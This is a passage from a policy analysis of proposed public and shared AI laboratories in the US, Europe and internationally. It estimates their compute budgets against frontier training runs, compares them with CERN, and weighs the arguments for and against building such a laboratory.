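Reviewing a commercial model gives better evidence about whether it is dangerous than building an open model does, and it costs far less. Reviewers can also examine models that no public project could afford to build. But an open model is better for finding out what causes a behavior. The $120 million compute budget for delayed parity would pay for about 120 reviews the size of Apollo's, if there were enough qualified reviewers and companies gave them access.

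## Proposals for a public laboratory at frontier scale

Matching the best closed models costs more than any university can pay, but a large government could afford it. Politicians, researchers and companies have proposed several public or shared laboratories. Most of the proposed money is for computing hardware, and few plans name a team that would use it to build a comparable model.

### Plans in the United States

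Klyman and colleagues want the government to back new academic institutions that would offer a "public option for safe and trustworthy AI". The precedents they cite include federal laboratories such as Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore. They also want universities to adopt "team science", which means organizing specialists from many fields around one large project instead of giving each professor a few graduate students. This would require universities to change how they award credit and tenure.

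Klyman and colleagues don't estimate the cost of such an institution, but they cite a federal commission's recommendation, taken up by a bipartisan Senate group, that the government spend $32 billion a year on non-defense AI. By the earlier estimates, matching the frontier of late 2026 would cost about $9 billion for the final training run and perhaps another $9 billion for experiments. The $32 billion could pay for one attempt a year and leave about $14 billion for all other non-defense AI research.

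The CREATE AI Act is much more modest. It would give NAIRR, the national pool of research computing, a permanent basis in law. FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource* reports that two Democratic and two Republican senators reintroduced the bill in 2026 and the House has a companion bill. Researchers would get computing time, datasets, access to models and places to test them, but the bill wouldn't create a team to build a model.

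If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new members arrive in January, its sponsors will have to start again. Democrats won both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new majority is mostly promising to investigate AI companies, chip exports and data centers. Don Beyer, one of the House bill's sponsors, will co-chair a new cross-party AI caucus, which may help the bill.

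The plan for the full resource budgeted $2.6 billion over six years, including $2.25 billion for computing and other resources. A 2024 calculation estimated that it could buy about one-twentieth as many chips as six large technology companies, and would have about 1/200 of the total computation funded by all private AI investment. The calculation assumed the companies would keep buying chips at their 2023 rate, which they soon exceeded.

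With current figures, the resource looks smaller still. At the list price of $9.25 per GPU-hour, $2.25 billion would rent

$$\frac{2.25\times10^{9}}{9.25\times8{,}760\times6}\approx4{,}600$$

At the price the University at Albany paid, the resource's budget would buy about 26,000 GPUs, before electricity and staff. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has 550,000, which is about 20 times as many, and about 120 times the number the budget could fund for six years. The gap of "one to two orders of magnitude" is now the gap with a single company's machine, and the gap with the whole industry is closer to three. The Decoder's *Europe's €200 billion AI bet signals a new era* put the investment of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta at nearly $320 billion in 2025, about 850 times the resource's yearly budget. Not all of that money buys AI chips, but the companies have kept expanding since.

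Other Americans want laboratories that build open models. In 2025, Nathan Lambert started the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models), a campaign with no budget of its own. Its central request is for at least one American laboratory with 10,000 or more leading GPUs devoted to open models. The $152 million that the National Science Foundation and Nvidia awarded to Ai2 would rent 10,000 of them for about ten weeks. The Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) also backs calls for more open American models.

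Companies may build a strong open model before a public laboratory does, and without public money. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Nemotron coalition brings eight AI labs together* describes a group that includes Mistral, Perplexity and Thinking Machines. Nvidia and Mistral are training the group's first model on Nvidia's cloud, and the other members will contribute data and tests. However, Nvidia would control the machines and probably the release.

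### Plans in Europe

Europeans have talked for years about a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments fund together. Jörg Bienert, who led the German AI Association, called for one in 2021. In February 2025, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced large computing centers on what The Decoder calls a CERN-like model. According to Mobile World Live's *EC bets big on AI with €200B investment plan*, she said the centers would let "all our scientists and companies – not just the biggest" develop the most advanced very large models.

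These centers are now called AI gigafactories, and the Commission wants up to seven. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reports that the EU would pay up to €500 million for each of four smaller sites and up to €1 billion for each of three larger ones. National governments would match this, for a total of €10 billion. Avcioglu's *EU launches tender for up to 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) reports that the Commission expects at least €20 billion more from private investors. Applications closed on 12 November 2026. The Commission plans to choose the winners in early 2027, and the sites should open within 18 months of signing their contracts.

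In its second phase, a larger site must have at least four times as many advanced chips as Europe's most powerful AI factory. If JUPITER is the benchmark, the site would have about 96,000 chips. At the speeds used earlier, it could finish a training run the size of Grok 4's in two to four months. But industry will lead the gigafactories, and start-ups, manufacturers and public authorities will use them too. To keep von der Leyen's promise, a site would have to give one group of scientists most of its chips for months while everyone else waited.

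In June 2026, the Commission also chose the EUROPA consortium, through a contest, to develop an open model with more than 400 billion parameters that covers all 24 official EU languages, according to Pala's *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model* (2026). The Italian company Domyn leads the consortium, which includes the German research organization Fraunhofer. The prize is up to 2.5% of the EU supercomputing network's capacity for a year, according to Clubic's *24 langues, 400 milliards de paramètres* (2026).

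A 2.5% share of JUPITER alone would be 600 GPUs, or 1,800 if the whole network equals three JUPITERs. Domyn has its own cluster of 5,760 newer Nvidia chips, which could do roughly 5 to 14 times as much training in a year as the public prize. EUROPA is therefore better described as a company project with public help. *Sovereign Compute* says the winner must follow open science principles and give the public broad access to its models, but this doesn't clearly oblige Domyn to publish its training data.

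The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), the newest plan, comes closest to a public laboratory. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission on 2 December 2026, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that this sum includes computing time and engineering help as well as cash. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* attributes over €800 million of the total to two companies, the chipmaker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of a German retail group.

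The seven governments are also considering whether to provide 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years. That equals about 11,400 GPUs running nonstop, slightly more than Switzerland's Alps supercomputer has. They haven't decided which machines would supply the hours. If the hours come in small pieces from many supercomputers, they will suit many small experiments better than one large model.

EFAI may not build a language model. Its founders want it to study models of the physical world, simulation, new ways of learning and tools for science. They promise open science but also hope to create companies from the results, and they haven't chosen licenses for the models. The laboratory is expected to start work in the second quarter of 2027.

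Europe's AI announcements often count the same money twice. *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race* (Warso, 2026) points out that the European Commission can't create new money within its seven-year budget, so it repackages existing programs. The €1 billion that the Commission celebrated in April 2026 matched a yearly target it had set in 2018. RAISE, its virtual institute for AI in science, connects researchers with computing, data and funding. It began with €107 million, according to *Europe funds AI science institute to close gap with US and China* (Jones, 2025).

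In November 2026, 59 European founders and scientists asked for a dedicated AI allocation in the 2028–2034 budget. IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026) reports that they want independent AI institutes run by scientists and funded by both the EU and national governments. They didn't name a sum.

### International plans

In April 2026, the AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organizations, launched Project Tapestry, a plan for several countries to train one open model together without giving up their data (AI Alliance, 2026). Each participant could then adapt the shared model to its own language and laws. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun is the project's chief science adviser. The Alliance says that India's BharatGen has joined and that people from countries including Japan, Switzerland and Vietnam attended the first technical workshop. The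 announcements do not include a budget.

Training across countries is technically difficult because the sites must keep their copies of the model in step. Sending a 1.07-terabyte copy of Marin's largest model once over a connection of 10 gigabits per second would take

$$\frac{8\times1.07\times10^{12}}{10^{10}}\approx860\ \text{seconds}$$

Marin completed a training step about every 18 seconds, so if the sites exchanged copies of the model after every step, the run would take nearly 50 times as long. Exchanging them only every 500 steps would lengthen the run by about 10%, but the copies drift apart between exchanges, which can make the combined model worse. Each site would also need enough GPUs to train the whole model, so Tapestry could pool the computing of several national laboratories but can't easily combine many small university clusters.

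The non-profit Current AI has more money, with $400 million committed by backers including France, Google DeepMind and Salesforce, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI*. That is more than three times the compute budget estimated earlier for delayed parity, though Current AI also has other expenses.

### What the plans could train

The table compares how many training runs the size of Grok 4's each plan could support. It uses the speeds and list prices given earlier and leaves out experiments and staff.

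| Plan | Resources | Grok 4-sized runs | Who would be in charge | Openness | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US research resource | $2.25 billion over six years | 0.8 to 1.9 in total | National Science Foundation | Depends on the user | Bill in Congress |
| ATOM Project's laboratory | 10,000 GPUs | 0.3 to 0.7 a year | Undecided | Open models | Campaign |
| One large EU gigafactory | At least 96,000 chips | 3 to 6 a year | Industry-led consortium | Depends on the user | Winners due in early 2027 |
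| EUROPA | 600 to 1,800 GPUs for a year, without Domyn's own | 0.01 to 0.04 | Domyn | Open model, data unclear | Chosen in June |
| EFAI | 100 million GPU-hours a year | 0.2 to 0.8 a year | Non-profit laboratory | Open science, licenses undecided | Opens in 2027 |
| Current AI | $400 million | 0.1 to 0.3 in total | Non-profit | Free public tools | Operating |

Only a gigafactory could train a model of Grok 4's size in a reasonable time, and frontier training runs are probably already several times larger. They could grow another tenfold or more by the time a gigafactory opens in 2028.

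Delayed parity is much more realistic. A run the size of Inkling's would take about 9 million GPU-hours on chips like those in Alps, which is less than a tenth of what EFAI might get each year. The ATOM Project's laboratory could finish one in about a month. If their sponsors deliver what they have discussed, either could repeatedly build open models in the same class as strong open-weight ones.

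### How far the comparison with CERN holds

No European country wanted to pay for the largest particle accelerators alone, so governments pooled their money and shared one machine at CERN. They have kept funding CERN for about 70 years, and an AI laboratory would need the same commitment because its models would quickly become outdated. CERN's biggest experiments also list thousands of authors on a paper, far more than the hundred or so people behind Apertus. Klyman and colleagues cite CERN and Fermilab, an American physics laboratory, as evidence that large academic collaborations can work.

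Unlike a public AI laboratory, CERN has no commercial rivals, so it could take about 15 years to get from approving the Large Hadron Collider to the first collisions without a company discovering the Higgs boson first. A public AI laboratory that took even two years to get running would mostly be studying abilities that companies already sell. It would also compete with those companies for staff. According to Klyman and colleagues, the average American computer science professor earned $113,000 a year, while AI research scientists at companies such as Meta earned $335,000.

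An AI laboratory would also have to replace its machines more often than CERN does. The collider started up in 2008, and CERN expects to finish its current upgrade around 2030. Supercomputers usually last about five years, so an AI laboratory would need four or five over the same period. CERN's entire annual budget, a little over a billion Swiss francs, is less than the lowest estimate given earlier for a single attempt at parity.

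CERN's founding treaty bars the organization from military work and requires it to publish its results. These terms are easy to accept for research on particle collisions but would be harder to accept for a frontier model, which could help soldiers and criminals attack computer systems. Companies would also pay well for early access. Member governments would probably argue over who gets the weights, and the laboratory might have to keep them secret for months after training.

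Even CERN is relying on a company to help build a large AI model. Marchandon reports in *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare* that they will train a model on billions of simulated collisions. CERN has the data and the scientific problem, while Mistral has experience building large models. This arrangement may suit many sciences, but it wouldn't provide an independent check on AI companies.

The gigafactories have a shared machine, as CERN does, but no shared research program. EFAI is more like CERN because it would have both, but unlike CERN, it would depend on a chipmaker for a large part of its budget.

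### Which kind of institution

A partnership between universities is the easiest to start, since the partners already have staff and sometimes machines. Apertus shows that such a partnership can build a large model and stay independent, but also that it loses people quickly and has to share its computer. Klosowski (2026), in *US should help hospitals and universities build AI*, adds that a university has little reason to stay in a shared project if it pays for electricity and staff but gets little access to the results. He recommends that partners agree in advance on what each will receive.

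Non-profit laboratories can offer engineers permanent jobs and make decisions quickly. Two non-profits, Ai2 and Open Athena, have built some of the best fully open models with fewer people than Apertus. But they depend on grants and gifts, and one large donor can decide whether they build another model.

The strongest model from any of these institutions is K2 Horizon, built by a university that Abu Dhabi's government set up and funds. This suggests steady public money matters more than an institution's exact legal form. But K2 Horizon may not be fully open yet, and researchers who depend on one government may hesitate to embarrass it.

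A consortium led by a company, like EUROPA, brings experience and extra machines, but the company's owners may sell it. *Sovereign Compute* notes that Canada's Cohere bought Aleph Alpha, one of Europe's best-known AI companies, in April 2026, which left Aleph Alpha's commitments to European independence in doubt.

EFAI's founders are trying to combine these forms. A consortium of governments would hold the computing time and own a non-profit company, which would hire researchers, choose projects and allocate the computing time. Governments could therefore protect the laboratory from a sale without managing its research, though they could still pressure it by withholding computing time.

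An American-style national laboratory may be a better fit for a model with dangerous abilities. The University of California ran Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore for decades, so a university can manage secure sites and specialist staff outside its ordinary departments. But these laboratories are used to secrecy. Lawmakers would have to require the laboratory to publish its data and methods and to admit outside reviewers, or the public would pay for another closed model.

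### The case for building one

The main benefit would be independent evidence, since scientists could experiment on a strong model without a company's permission. The laboratory's leaders, like a company's, would want their model to look good, so outsiders would still need to repeat the tests.

A public laboratory would also train people. Klyman and colleagues worry that students will soon have to take a job at a company to learn how powerful systems work. Many of the laboratory's graduates would join those companies anyway, but that loss would be partly offset by those who worked on safety there or became evaluators or regulators. Students can learn most of these skills on a model of Marin's size, however, so teaching alone doesn't justify paying for a model that matches frontier systems.

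A third reason is to reduce the power of a few companies. Klyman and colleagues argue that well-funded academics could give lawmakers more neutral advice than corporate lobbyists do. Open-weight models have already weakened the companies' hold on the market. Mozilla reports that in August 2026 eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, were open-weight. Seven of those eight were Chinese, though, and users still couldn't examine how the developers had made them. A public laboratory would do more to make that information available than to lower prices or widen choice.

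A public laboratory would still depend on the chipmakers. AMD is a founding partner of EFAI, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm for the gigafactories. A government could also misuse a powerful model of its own. Both risks are reasons to give the laboratory several funders and an independent board.

### The case against it

Matching frontier models would cost billions of dollars per attempt, and the price is rising. Governments do spend such sums on other research, and the EU has already found up to €10 billion for gigafactories, but a government that paid once and then stopped would soon own an outdated model. Matching them after a delay is easier to defend because a funding cut would slow the laboratory without making it useless.

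Governments are also slow. More than three years will pass between the first announcement of the gigafactories and their opening. The 59 founders and scientists warn that anything left out of the EU's next long-term budget won't exist before 2035. Officials can move faster when the machines already exist, and the contest that EUROPA won took four months. A laboratory could avoid most political delays if its budget were guaranteed for several years before it hired anyone.

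Some people also fear that a public laboratory would speed up a dangerous race, and its political sponsors give them reason to. After the Paris summit where EFAI was launched, Emmanuel Macron said of Europe and AI that "we can win this race and we want to win this race," according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). A laboratory that stayed some months behind the leaders, as its charter could require, would put less pressure on them, though it would still publish methods that companies could use. The objection seems strong if the laboratory aims to match the leaders and fairly weak if it follows them.

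The hardest objection to answer is that the money could do more good elsewhere. A bipartisan draft bill in the House would give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI models, $100 million a year for three years (FedScoop, *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*). By the lowest estimate, a single attempt at parity with frontier systems would cost as much as 24 years of that funding.

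Mozilla has put $5 million into a smaller project with the Canadian AI institute Mila to make existing open models easier for hospitals, charities and small companies to run. Lin and colleagues suggest that research groups record every dataset, model and training step in a common format, so that one group can repeat or extend another's work. Many small teams could then do this without a new institution.

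Evaluation and small models can't fully replace a large open model, because companies can refuse evaluators the access they need and small models don't show every danger. But a government with $100 million a year could fund both evaluation and a model of Marin's size. The model's compute budget would be about $27 million by the earlier estimate, leaving $73 million for evaluators and for the staff to build the model.
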